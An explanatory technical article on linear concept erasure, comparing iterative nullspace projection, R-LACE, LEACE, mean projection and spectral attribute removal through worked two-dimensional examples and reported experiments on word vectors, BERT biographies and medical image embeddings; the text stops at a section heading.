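# Linear concept erasure and the limits of projection when features are noisy and entangled

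## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Linear concept erasure edits the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the presence of a medical device in an X-ray. Early work in 2016 removed gender stereotypes from word vectors, and researchers now apply the same idea to language models, image models and hospital data. The methods need only a set of vectors and a label for each one, and they don't change the model's parameters.

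At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of d numbers, where d is often 768 or more. This list is called the input's representation, or embedding. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a laptop, whose maker, size and colour should all be encoded in a good representation. The colour may be spread across all d numbers rather than stored in one. The concept label z records the attribute to be erased for each example, such as whether the laptop is black. The task label y records what users of the representation should still be able to predict, such as the maker.

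A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from representations. It multiplies each of the d numbers in a representation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. The weights also form a vector, and examples that lie far along its direction get a high total. An eraser is a single function applied to every representation, with the aim that even a new probe trained on the edited vectors cannot use them to predict the label.

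### Why people erase concepts

The original motive for concept erasure was fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites decisions on hiring or loans, which should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. *LEACE* (2023) reports a typical experiment, in which researchers encoded short biographies with the 2018 language model BERT and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. For every profession, they compared the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. The root mean square of this gap across professions was 0.198. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced it to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

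Erasure can also test what a model relies on. If no predictor can recover a concept from a representation, the rest of the network cannot use it either, provided the predictors are at least as powerful as the network. A researcher can therefore erase the concept and check whether performance drops. *LEACE* tests parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) this way in LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. Erasing them at every layer raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The test is useful because a network can encode a concept without relying on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé screener that represents an applicant's gender but does not base its score on it.

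A more recent use of erasure is privacy. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of medical images instead of the images themselves, because embeddings take less storage and bandwidth and are quicker to train on. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies embeddings of chest X-rays that a hospital releases so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The embeddings also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of a past invasive treatment that the recipients have no reason to know about. The hospital could erase the information about the tube from the embeddings before releasing them.

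The most ambitious use of concept erasure is to control model behaviour. Fel and colleagues want developers to train models under rules such as "do not rely on this concept", for instance to stop a language model from preferring an answer because it flatters the user. They list removing a concept's direction during training as one of several tools for this. Concept erasure also appears outside language and medicine. In visual place recognition, where a robot must recognise the same street in different conditions, *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) points out that a correction researchers in the field had devised independently is, by definition, a linear concept eraser.

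### Two groups in two dimensions

In a simple case, each representation has two numbers, and half of the examples have the concept. Representations of examples with the concept are centred on (1, 0), and the rest are centred on (−1, 0). The mean difference, which is the average representation of the first group minus that of the second, is therefore (2, 0).

Variance measures how widely a single coordinate spreads around its average. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over all examples, of the product of their deviations from their respective averages. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so a point that lies high also tends to lie far to the right. Pooling the groups adds variance only in the first coordinate, because the group centres differ only there. Each centre is 1 away from the overall average,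 which adds 1² = 1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 0) |
| Covariance matrix within each group | rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) |
| Total covariance matrix | rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) |
| Cross-covariance with the concept label | (0.5, 0) |
| Direction of the best linear classifier | (1, −0.8) |

The cross-covariance is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label z, coded as 0 or 1. For a binary concept, it is a multiple of the difference between the group means, and the factor is a quarter when the groups are the same size.

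In the last row, the best linear classifier gives the second coordinate a weight of −0.8, even though the groups have the same average on that coordinate and it is useless on its own for telling them apart. Because the coordinates covary within each group, the second carries information about the noise in the first, and subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels part of that noise. The score x₁ − 0.8x₂ still separates the group averages by 2, but its standard deviation within a group is 0.6 instead of 1. If both groups follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time, while one that also uses the second is right about 95% of the time.

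In general, the best direction is the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix times the mean difference. It matches the direction of the mean difference when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every coordinate, but the two generally differ, and in the example they are 39 degrees apart. The shared noise moves points along (0.8, 1), and the weights (1, −0.8) are perpendicular to that line. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) likewise argues that the direction of a linear model's weights depends more on the noise the model must cancel than on the signal it detects.

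Brain researchers ran into this problem early because they wanted to read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) examined which methods allow such a reading. Later work uses "filter" for the weight vector and "pattern" for the direction in which the data shift. Multiplying the filter by the total covariance matrix gives the pattern. In the example, the result is (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), which again points along the mean difference.

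The weights and the pattern differ more in real models than in the two-dimensional example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the directions for 150 probes in two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, against 0.78 in the two-dimensional example. Some of this gap may come from instability, since the weights also varied more with the questions used for training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can find a direction that separates the classes better than the line between their averages does. The weights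 are therefore the better choice for detecting a concept, but the choice between the two directions matters a great deal when the goal is to delete it.

In whitened coordinates, the best classifier's direction is the same as the direction of the mean difference. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. The pooled points of the example form a rough ellipse, with a standard deviation of 1.56 along an axis that tilts 29 degrees upwards and 0.75 across it. Dividing by the standard deviation along each of these two axes turns the ellipse into a circle.

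### Deleting a direction

The usual tool for deletion is a projection, a linear map that changes nothing further when applied a second time. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero, which is what it deletes. Its range is the set of its possible outputs.

Both orthogonal and oblique projections can delete the horizontal direction from the point (3, 1). The orthogonal projection moves the point onto the vertical axis, at (0, 1). An oblique projection has the same kernel but maps onto a line that is not perpendicular to it. If that line passes through (0.8, 1), the point lands there. Both maps discard the original horizontal position and give the two groups the same average. The oblique one replaces the horizontal position with 0.8 times the vertical coordinate, which is a reasonable guess given the covariance, and moves this point 2.2 units instead of 3.

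### What counts as erased

The standard criterion for erasure is linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers. With two equally sized groups, the best constant guess is a 50% chance of each. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to all groups having the same mean representation.

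*Null It Out* used an older definition, under which a concept is erased if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common label. Accuracy is a coarse measure for this. If only one patient in twenty has a chest tube, a probe may rank patients quite well by how likely they are to have one and still be no more accurate than answering "no tube" for everyone.

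*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) distinguishes linear guardedness, where every linear classifier fails, from the stronger condition of statistical independence, where the edited vectors contain no information about the concept. For example, if one group is spread evenly around a small circle and the other around a larger circle with the same centre, the two groups have the same average. The concept is therefore linearly guarded, but the distance from the centre still separates the groups perfectly.

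Many studies measure how much a classifier can recover by reporting the AUROC. This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate alone scores 0.92, the second alone 0.5, and the best linear combination 0.99. The AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no" and does not depend on how common the concept is.

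Any such score is hard to interpret without knowing which data produced it. An eraser computes its means and covariances from a sample, the fitting data, and equalises the group means of that sample. A linear probe fitted to the same sample must then give a constant score and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however badly the eraser does on other data. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four vision models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes, using different people to fit the eraser, train the attackers and test them. On the fitting data, the linear probe scored 0.5 every time. On the test people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the vision model, and a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

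Testing a probe only on its training data makes a concept look easier to detect than it is. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts with far more dimensions than examples, and every probe separated its training examples perfectly. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Testing an eraser only on the data used to fit it causes the opposite error, making the concept look more thoroughly removed than it is.

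### Three sources of trouble

People who call a concept's direction "noisy and entangled" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Sampling error arises because the eraser is fitted to a limited number of examples. With 50 examples per group in the two-dimensional case, the estimated mean difference typically differs from the true (2, 0) by about 0.2 in each coordinate. Projecting out the estimate therefore leaves a little of the true difference behind. These small errors add up in hundreds of dimensions, but more data reduces them.

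Labels can also be wrong. He and colleagues rejected three widely used collections of chest X-rays, partly because their labels came from radiologists' reports and not from experts who marked up the images. Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If a tenth of the labels in each group flip at random, the mean difference shrinks from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0) but keeps its direction, and a projection uses only the direction. If annotators overlook chest tubes in dark images, however, the group labelled "tube" is brighter than it should be. The mean difference then includes some of the brightness direction, and collecting more data labelled the same way will not remove it.

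Entanglement is an overlap between the concept and other information, and it persists even with unlimited data and perfect labels. The overlap can come from correlated labels. In the hospital data of He and colleagues, about 88% of images with a chest tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without, so whatever separates images with a tube from those without also separates the diagnoses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states that when the labels correlate, keeping what predicts the task may also keep the concept predictable. The overlap can also be geometric, even when the labels are independent. If a task's groups differ by (1, 1) and the concept's by (2, 0), an orthogonal projection that removes the concept also reduces the task's difference to (0, 1).

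### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about what an eraser should do. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Null It Out*, argue that many directions carry a concept, so their method, INLP, trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats until new probes fail. *LEACE* argues that a single projection is enough for a binary concept, provided it removes the difference between the class means rather than the direction of a probe's weights. Others think an eraser should also protect the task, as the recent method SPLINCE does by preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. Still others hold that no linear edit removes what a network encodes nonlinearly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* gave early evidence for this view, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defends it and seeks guarantees against nonlinear attackers as well.

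They differ on how much of the concept remains in new data when the direction is estimated from a limited sample, and on how much of the concept an eraser must leave, or how much task information it must lose, when the concept and the task are associated. They also differ on whether erasing a concept from a representation changes what the network does.

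## The case for removing directions one after another

Linear concept erasure began with word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word in a vocabulary. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang et al., 2016) examined public 300-dimensional word vectors that the word2vec algorithm had computed from Google News articles. Words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and differences between vectors often match relationships between words. For example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". But the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

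### A single direction for gender

A single word pair, even an obvious one like "she" minus "he", gives an unreliable gender direction because words can have other uses, as "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. The researchers took the differences for ten pairs, including she/he, mother/father and Mary/John, and computed their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. This component explained most of the variance, far more than the first component of ten random vectors did.

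They then subtracted the component along this direction from the vector of every gender-neutral word. Words like "queen", whose definitions include gender, kept that component. The researchers also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally far from a neutral word like "babysit". To identify the gendered words, they picked 218 using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier that extended the list to 6,449 out of a vocabulary of 3 million. The procedure depends on that list, whereas later erasers apply the same function to every vector.

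To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the relationship between "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers about each. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before the edit and 6% after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

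These tests did not include training a new classifier to recover gender from the edited vectors. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg looked for remaining bias and found that words formerly biased toward the same gender still lay close together. One possible remedy was to delete more directions. Ben Schmidt had already proposed this in 2015, independently of the word2vec study, with one direction for each pair of gendered words, though someone still had to choose the pairs.

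### How Iterative Nullspace Projection works

INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, finds the directions from labelled data instead:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept label from the representations.
2. Project every representation orthogonally onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors that contribute nothing to its score.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors.
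4. Repeat until a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

For a binary concept, the probe has a single weight vector w. With w scaled to length 1, the projection replaces each x with x − (w·x)w, so each round removes one dimension. The old probe then gives every example the same score, so it can no longer distinguish the two classes.

If training in each round starts from zero weights and follows the gradient of a convex loss, the new weight vector is a linear combination of the projected examples, so it is perpendicular to every direction that earlier rounds deleted. The whole sequence is therefore a single orthogonal projection, and the order of the deletions doesn't matter. Each round changes the distance between any two vectors by no more than their difference along the deleted direction.

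The reason to repeat the procedure is that one probe rarely finds all the information about a concept. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, several directions can each partly capture a concept, so a new classifier often still predicts it better than chance after the first direction is removed. They argued that the gender information in word vectors is spread across "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions, many of which nobody would think to choose by hand.

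### INLP on the two-dimensional example

In the two-dimensional example, the best linear classifier has weights (1, −0.8). INLP deletes that direction, which moves every point onto the line through the origin and (0.8, 1). A point's position along the line is (0.8x₁ + x₂)/1.28, where 1.28 is the length of (0.8, 1). The group centres are then at 0.62 and −0.62, so they are still about 1.25 apart.

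The variance within each group along this line is (0.64 + 1.28 + 1)/1.64 = 1.78, so the standard deviation is 1.33. The two groups overlap heavily, but if they are Gaussian, a new classifier is still right about 68% of the time, down from 95% before the deletion.

The second round deletes the only remaining direction, which moves every point to the origin and erases the second coordinate too. If the task label depended on that coordinate, INLP would have removed the information needed to predict the label along with the concept.

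The first round doesn't fully remove the concept because a projection removes only the part of the mean difference that lies along the deleted direction. The probe's weights point 39 degrees away from the mean difference, so a little over 60% of it remains. The new probe therefore succeeds because of this angle, not because the concept has a second, separate encoding.

### The original INLP experiments

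Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, another public set of word vectors, using the 150,000 most common words. They ranked the words by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction and took the 7,500 most male, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network trained on the edited vectors still reached 85.0%. The 35 rounds could delete more than 35 directions because each probe distinguished all three classes and so had more than one weight vector.

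INLP worked better because it learned its directions from data, not merely because it removed more of them. After ten rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 54.4%. Deleting ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs, the same ten that the word2vec study had used, left it at 80.7%.

It is less clear that the experiment shows gender to have many separate encodings. The experiment labeled words male or female by their position along a single direction, "he" minus "she". Other directions could predict the label only because words' positions along them covary with their positions along that one. This is the same mechanism as in the two-dimensional example, but with many more dimensions.

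Another experiment varied how strongly the concept and the task were associated. The task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, and the concept was whether it was in African American or Standard American English, which the dataset used as a stand-in for race. Both labels were balanced overall, but the researchers varied the share of each dialect within each sentiment. They applied INLP to a hidden layer of the sentiment classifier and retrained the last layer. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies a given sentiment.

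| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

INLP reduced the gap in every case, and by two thirds at 80%. But the loss of accuracy grew sharply as dialect and sentiment became more strongly associated. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because dialect helps predict sentiment when the two are associated, and erasure removes that cue. Yet in the balanced data, where dialect offered no such cue, a classifier reached 76% accuracy. The drop to 66% or 67% therefore suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment itself.

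The largest experiment used 393,423 short biographies and 28 professions. It tested three representations of each biography, with 100 INLP probes for word counts, 150 for summed word vectors and 300 for BERT. With BERT, the root-mean-square gap between men and women across professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy in predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

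In the tweet and biography experiments, each round of INLP trained its probe on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses, rather than on the whole dataset. A concept that is unpredictable across all professions together can still be predictable among nurses, and fairness measures usually compare people within a profession. Training within classes makes INLP more thorough, but the number of probes then depends on more than how one concept is encoded in one population.

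The researchers called their choice of the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary. In the tweet data with the 80% share, accuracy barely fell over the first 180 rounds while the gap shrank substantially, and after that both fell faster. Users can choose the number of rounds based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose for a smaller gap.

### A game with a fixed number of directions

Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, asked how few directions would be enough. Instead of deleting whatever a probe happens to use, they searched for the projection that does the most damage to every linear probe. They wrote the search as a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that deletes k directions:

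min over θ, max over P, of the sum over all examples of loss(z, θ·Px)

The classifier's weights should make the loss small, and the projection should make it large. The user fixes k in advance, ideally at the smallest value that works.

For squared error, the game has an exact solution with k = 1, which is to delete the direction of the cross-covariance between the representation and the label. In the two-dimensional example, this is the horizontal direction (1, 0). Both groups then have the same average, and the second coordinate is unchanged. INLP with the same loss starts by deleting (1, −0.8) and takes two rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. INLP does reach the optimum with a probe that maximizes covariance with the label instead of minimizing prediction error.

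For the logistic loss, which classifiers commonly use, they found no such formula, and the game is hard to solve directly because the set of allowed projections is not convex. For example, averaging the projection that deletes the horizontal direction with the one that deletes the vertical gives a map that halves both coordinates, which is not a projection. Their method, R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure), temporarily allows such maps. Each map multiplies a set of perpendicular directions by factors between 0 and 1 that add up to d − k. R-LACE alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the map to increase the classifier's loss. At the end, it keeps the d − k directions with the largest factors and deletes the rest, so that the result is a projection.

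This alternation is not guaranteed to converge, and in practice the loss did not converge smoothly. The researchers therefore periodically trained a classifier to convergence against the current projection, and kept the projection if the classifier did no better on separate development data than always guessing the most common label. They report that they found such a projection every time they ran the algorithm for long enough.

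On the GloVe vectors, R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50% by deleting one direction, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. This contradicted the idea that removing gender information requires deleting many directions. Deleting up to ten principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs, as in the 2016 method, did not significantly change how well a classifier could predict gender.

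The gap was just as wide on the biographies. The researchers reduced BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, applied each eraser and retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Edit to BERT's vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
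| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

INLP had to delete a third of the dimensions to achieve what R-LACE achieved by deleting just one. Even when both methods deleted 100, R-LACE lowered profession accuracy far less than INLP did. This difference almost vanished when the researchers first trained BERT itself on the professions. Deleting 100 directions with INLP then lowered accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

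After R-LACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender from the GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy. An erased attribute can also remain visible in an image. Deleting one direction from the raw pixels of small photographs of faces stopped a linear classifier from detecting glasses, because the deletion added something like sunglasses to every face.

### The same data in other coordinates

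The number of INLP rounds also depends on the coordinates used for the representation. In the two-dimensional example, we can keep the second coordinate as v = x₂ and replace the first with u = x₁ − 0.8x₂. This change loses no information, since x₁ = u + 0.8v. The group centres stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but within each group u now has a variance of 0.36 and no covariance with v.

The best classifier now has weights (1, 0). It gives every example the same score as before and is still right 95% of the time. But deleting its direction leaves only v, which has the same distribution in both groups. So INLP stops after one round instead of two and keeps half of the representation instead of none.

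*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (August 2026) proves the general version of this result. The proof uses two independent Gaussian variables, S and N, and a concept that depends only on whether S is positive. The representation is (S + aN, N), where the shear a sets how much of the second coordinate is added to the first. Repeatedly deleting the direction found by a least-squares probe takes one round when a is zero and two rounds otherwise, whether or not the probe's training penalises large weights. For any value of a, deleting a single suitably chosen direction would make the representation independent of the concept.

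The theorem assumes unlimited data and a probe that stops only when nothing is left to predict, so the researchers also ran a practical version. They copied the procedure of *Interpreting physics in video world models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which counted perpendicular probes and took tens of directions as a sign that a video model spreads physical variables widely. The target was an angle, which the probe predicted as a sine and a cosine, and each update deleted both of the probe's weight vectors. An update counted only if the probe explained at least 10% of the target's variance on held-out examples and its average error was at most 80 degrees.

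With 4,000 examples and no shear, the procedure accepted exactly one update in all 20 runs. With shears between 0.5 and 2, it accepted at least two in all 20 runs. With a weak shear of 0.25, it again accepted only one update. This fits the theory, because at that shear the probe can explain only about 5% of the variance after the first deletion, which is below the threshold. At a shear of 1, it can explain about 20%.

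The count averaged 5.75 at that shear, even though the researchers allowed no more than eight updates. Each update deleted two directions, but the representation had only four dimensions, so the later updates cannot all have removed something new. The copied procedure multiplies its projections together without ensuring that each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. INLP's published implementation avoids this problem by recomputing a single projection from all the probes. Sample size also affected the count. With 500 examples, nine of the 20 runs without shear accepted a second update.

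The effect also appears in a real network's features, although the test stretched those features artificially. The researchers took representations of photographs from V-JEPA2, a video model, and deleted directions that predicted whether a hand was touching an object. Before any deletion, linear probes scored an AUROC of 0.822. After ten deletions, new probes averaged 0.665 on held-out photographs. When they first stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others, made the same ten deletions and then undid the stretching, new probes averaged 0.776. Stretching gave a higher score in all 25 comparisons. Rotating the coordinates instead made no difference.

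A network can compute exactly the same function with different coordinates at a given layer, provided the next layer's weights change to match. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different INLP counts for the same concept. A researcher can still choose to study one model in the coordinates it has, but the count then depends on that choice as well as on the concept.

### What the number of rounds measures

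If INLP reaches chance after n rounds with a binary probe, then deleting n directions was enough for that probe on that data. So n is an upper limit on how many directions one has to delete, but the minimum can be far lower, and for linear guardedness of a binary concept it is never more than one.

The limit can be so loose that it is almost uninformative. In an eight-dimensional test in the August 2026 paper, deleting two directions was enough to remove the target completely. Deleting one direction at a time took two rounds in the original coordinates. After each of 50 random changes of coordinates that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, it took eight rounds, which deleted the whole space. Using the data's own covariance to decide which directions count as perpendicular, much as whitening does, brought this back to two rounds every time. This method works exactly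 only with the true covariance, and common ways of stabilising an estimate from limited data break it.

Ravfogel and colleagues were still right that many directions can predict gender, and this redundancy matters when testing whether a small part of a representation reveals a concept. But even if 100 directions predict a concept, erasing it doesn't necessarily require deleting all 100, because the predictions may all rely on the same difference between class means. Some may also rely on features that merely correlate with the concept.

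The number of directions removed does measure how much INLP has taken out of the representation. Researchers who use erasure to test what a model relies on need that number for a fair control. Amnesic probing, for example, compares the damage from erasure with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* recommends reporting the count with the type of probe, its regularisation, the coordinates, the sample and the stopping rule, so that it can be compared across studies.

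## The case for a single projection

R-LACE's numerical search suggested that deleting one direction is enough to hide gender from a linear classifier. *LEACE* explained this a year later by proving that linear predictors can use a concept only if its groups have different average representations. A binary concept has two groups, and their averages differ along a single direction, so an eraser needs to delete only that direction.

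### Equal means and linear guardedness

A linear predictor's score for an example x is b + w·x, with weights w and a constant b. A loss function turns the score and the true label into a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty. If the loss is convex, the penalty for the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their penalties (Jensen's inequality). For example, if the correct score is 1, squared error gives scores of 0 and 2 a penalty of 1 each, while their average, 1, has a penalty of 0.

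One half of the theorem says that equal means imply linear guardedness. The proof works for any linear predictor:

1. Replace each example's score with the average score of its concept group. All examples in a group have the same label, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss falls or stays the same.
2. Because the score is linear, a group's average score is the score of its mean representation.
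3. If all groups have the same mean, every example now has the same score, and the predictor has become a constant guess.

Therefore, no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. The groups can still differ in spread or shape, because the proof uses only their averages.

The other half is that linear guardedness implies equal means. Linear guardedness covers every convex loss, so it is enough to examine one, the logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy). A classifier trained with this loss turns the score into a probability p that the example has the concept. As the score rises, the loss changes at the rate p − z, where z is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest.

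The best constant guess sets p to π, the share of examples that have the concept. Suppose we now give a single coordinate xᵢ a tiny positive weight. Each example's score changes in proportion to its xᵢ, so the average loss changes at this rate:

average of (π − z)xᵢ = −π(1 − π) × (mean of xᵢ with the concept − mean of xᵢ without it)

If the loss changes at a nonzero rate as the weight on a coordinate moves away from zero, a small weight of one sign or the other lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant guess. Linear guardedness therefore requires this rate to be zero for every coordinate. Since both groups contain examples, the two group means must then be equal. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of groups.

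In the two-dimensional example, π is one half and the means differ by (2, 0), so the rates are −0.5 and 0. A probe can lower its loss by using the first coordinate alone, but the second coordinate helps only once the probe already uses the first.

The rate is the negative of the covariance between xᵢ and the label, so equal means and zero cross-covariance are the same condition. Both are also equivalent to what fairness researchers call statistical parity when it is applied to scores, which means that every linear predictor has the same average score in each group.

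### Which maps meet the condition

An affine map multiplies a representation by a matrix P and adds a constant b. The constant has no effect on covariances, and the matrix can be taken outside:

Cov(Px + b, z) = P Cov(x, z)

An affine map x ↦ Px + b achieves linear guardedness if and only if P sends the cross-covariance between the features and the concept to zero. For a binary concept, the cross-covariance is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so P has to map the direction of that difference to zero.

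With k groups, the cross-covariance has one column per group. Each column is the group's mean minus the overall mean, multiplied by the group's share of the data. The columns add up to zero because the overall mean is the weighted average of the group means, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent. Erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT required removing 17 directions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still beat the majority guess.

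In the two-dimensional example, P has to send (1, 0) to zero, so the output can depend only on the second coordinate. Every map from (x₁, x₂) to (ax₂, cx₂) qualifies, for any a and c. Setting a = 0 and c = 1 gives the orthogonal projection onto the vertical axis, while setting both to zero sends every point to the origin, the same result as two rounds of INLP. By the theorem, all these maps erase the concept equally well, so choosing between them requires a second criterion.

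### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed the simplest such eraser, mean projection. It computes the difference between the two classes' mean representations and removes each representation's component along that direction. For n classes, it makes n − 1 projections.

They gave another reason why INLP needs so many rounds. INLP's usual probe for word vectors is a support vector machine, which looks for the direction with the widest gap between two groups. When the groups are separable, only the points at their edges determine that direction. Moving the interior points can shift a group's mean a long way without changing the probe, so deleting the probe's direction may leave the means far apart.

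*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) derives a similar method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), from covariances. SAL applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix between representations and labels. This finds pairs of directions, one in the representation space and one in the label space, and ranks the pairs by how strongly they covary. SAL then removes the highest-ranked directions from the representations. If it removes every direction with a non-zero covariance, it meets the condition for linear guardedness. For a binary label recorded as a single number, SAL is the same as mean projection.

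In practice, SAL needed two directions for gender. When Shao and colleagues deleted one direction from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier still identified male and female words perfectly. Deleting a second reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. The likely reason is that SAL's formula assumes all averages are zero. If the averages are not subtracted first, the top-ranked direction can be one that both groups share, and the direction that separates them can rank second.

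### One projection against 35 rounds of INLP

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated INLP's original experiments on the GloVe vectors with mean projection. With only male and female words, one projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to get that low. With neutral words added as a third class, mean projection deleted two directions and accuracy fell to about 34%, close to the 33% expected by chance. INLP needed 12 rounds for a similar result.

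They then compared the side effects with those of the full 35 rounds.

| Measure after erasure | Mean projection | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small neural network at predicting gender | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Nearest neighbours that changed, 40 random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbours that changed, 22 given names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| Agreement with human ratings of word similarity | 0.385 | 0.489 |
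| Three tests of gender stereotypes (0 is best) | 0.173, 0.191, 0.110 | 0.008, 0.084, −0.310 |

Mean projection disturbed the vectors much less, and when a first name gained a new neighbour, it was often another name. But INLP seemed to do better in the last two rows. Its agreement with human ratings rose well above the original 0.373, and its scores came closer to zero on two of the three stereotype tests. One explanation was that the extra rounds removed subtler traces of gender that a single projection missed.

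To test this, the researchers applied one mean projection and then deleted 34 random directions, favouring those in which the data vary most. Over 500 runs, agreement with human ratings averaged 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 lay within the 95% interval. Deleting 35 random directions without the mean projection gave 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender information.

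The stereotype scores also ended up close to INLP's on two tests and nearer to zero on the third. The mean projection did matter here, because random deletions alone slightly raised most of these scores. INLP's scores fluctuated from round to round, with no steady improvement after the first few.

This experiment was an easy case for a single projection because the labels came from the words' positions along "he" minus "she". Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tested the biographies, where the labels record each person's gender. The result shows that INLP's 300 rounds on BERT were excessive, but not that one direction is enough, because they deleted a separate mean difference for each of the 28 professions. By their figures, mean projection left a gap of 0.083 between men and women with 75.2% accuracy, while INLP left a gap of 0.065 with 74.7% accuracy.

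### Deriving the smallest edit

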